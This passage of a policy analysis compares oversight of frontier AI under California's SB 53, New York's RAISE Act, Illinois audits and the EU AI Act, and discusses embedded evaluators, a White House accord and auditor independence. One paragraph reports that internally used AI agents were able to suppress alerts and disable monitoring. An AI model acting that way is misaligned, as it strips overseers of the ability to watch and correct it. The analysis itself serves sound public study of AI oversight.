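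The code also names the same four risks as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI may therefore have written the tiers mainly for the Commission, and then found that California's law also required it to follow them.

| Law | Can outsiders learn of a departure? | Who judges it? | Can they reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Partly, through public reports and protected employees. Internal-use summaries are confidential | A court, if the attorney general sues | The act provides only for penalties, up to $1 million per violation |
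| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Partly, through published protocols and incident reports | A state office assesses developers, and the attorney general can sue | Mainly through penalties, up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yes, if auditors can see internal records | An independent auditor, every year | An audit can report a departure but can't by itself stop a model |
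| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, through documents the Commission demands and updates from developers that signed the code | The Commission, which can run its own tests | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU and impose fines |

SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A federal contract could therefore excuse a company from part of the law without California's agreement.

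### Evaluators inside the companies and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator who works alongside the developers could learn of a departure the day it happens, sooner than a lawsuit or an annual audit would reveal it. But the company admits evaluators by choice, so they can't order it to stop unless it gives them that power. They also need to be able to publish without the company's permission, or it could ignore their objections as easily as those of its own staff. It is unclear whether embedded evaluators have started work at either company.

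OpenAI has let outsiders examine an incident after it happened. METR, a research group that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. This shows that outside experts can do useful work when a company cooperates. An embedded evaluator, however, would be useful mainly for objecting before a risky test begins.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment is a start on staffing, but it is unclear whether any audit under the accord has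 begun.

A more modest voluntary scheme seems to have produced some results. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Bonta then cited that disclosure in his lawsuit. Other companies may disclose less if their disclosures can be used as evidence against them. But Bonta also accused OpenAI of concealment, so staying silent carries legal risk too. Regulators could encourage disclosure by reducing the penalty for departures that companies report promptly.

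### Objections to outside checks

**The company may pay its own auditor.** An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the contract, so a favourable audit is weak evidence if the company chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. When factories hired their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

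This is a good reason to change who hires AI auditors, but not to do without them. The scheme would be difficult to copy, though, because measuring whether a model might escape its developer's control is far harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and someone rechecking an AI audit needs an agreed method to repeat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the audits in a proposal for federal rules relied on methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist.

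Auditors can already answer simpler questions, such as whether a company assigned the tiers it promised. For that, they need a list of models and a list of tiers. Illinois could reasonably start with such questions in 2028 and add harder ones as the methods improve.

Oversight can also be hidden from the public. Companies have good reason to hide details that would help an attacker, and SB 53 lets them redact published documents if they describe what they removed and why. The state's own reporting will be less informative. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so readers may learn that incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

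Federal oversight is also partly hidden from the public. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, although many of its details remained confidential. If officials judge a departure in private, the public has to trust that they did. Officials could at least publish the company's name, the requirement it missed and their decision.

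Legal standards can go out of date. If legislators had written particular tests into law in 2023, companies might now be running tests that all new models pass or all fail, and not checking for newer dangers. SB 53 avoids this by letting companies write their own standards, but that also lets them lower a standard when it becomes inconvenient.

California could narrow that gap without writing the standards itself by requiring companies to give 30 days' public notice before they weaken a safeguard. Companies can now wait up to 30 days after a change to publish it. They could still strengthen a safeguard at once, and there could be a separate route for emergencies. The delay would be a burden if a rule proved unworkable just before a release, but outsiders could object while the old promise still applied.

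The most serious objection to SB 53 is that a law meant to make companies' promises reliable may lead them to promise less. It punishes a company that promises ten tests and runs nine, but not one that promises five and runs five, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise five.

There is little evidence that this has happened. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons and had already been free to amend the policy. Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's legal-compliance framework doesn't bind it on internal models fits the objection better. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promised an assessment of loss of control that its voluntary policy reportedly lacked, which is evidence against the objection.

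Companies have less reason to promise little if the law also sets a minimum they can't amend. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk sets such a minimum, provided the Commission is willing to call a company's own standard too low. California's SB 53 has no equivalent. Bonta's nuisance claim could partly fill that gap, because it depends on whether OpenAI's testing endangered the public, not on what OpenAI had promised.
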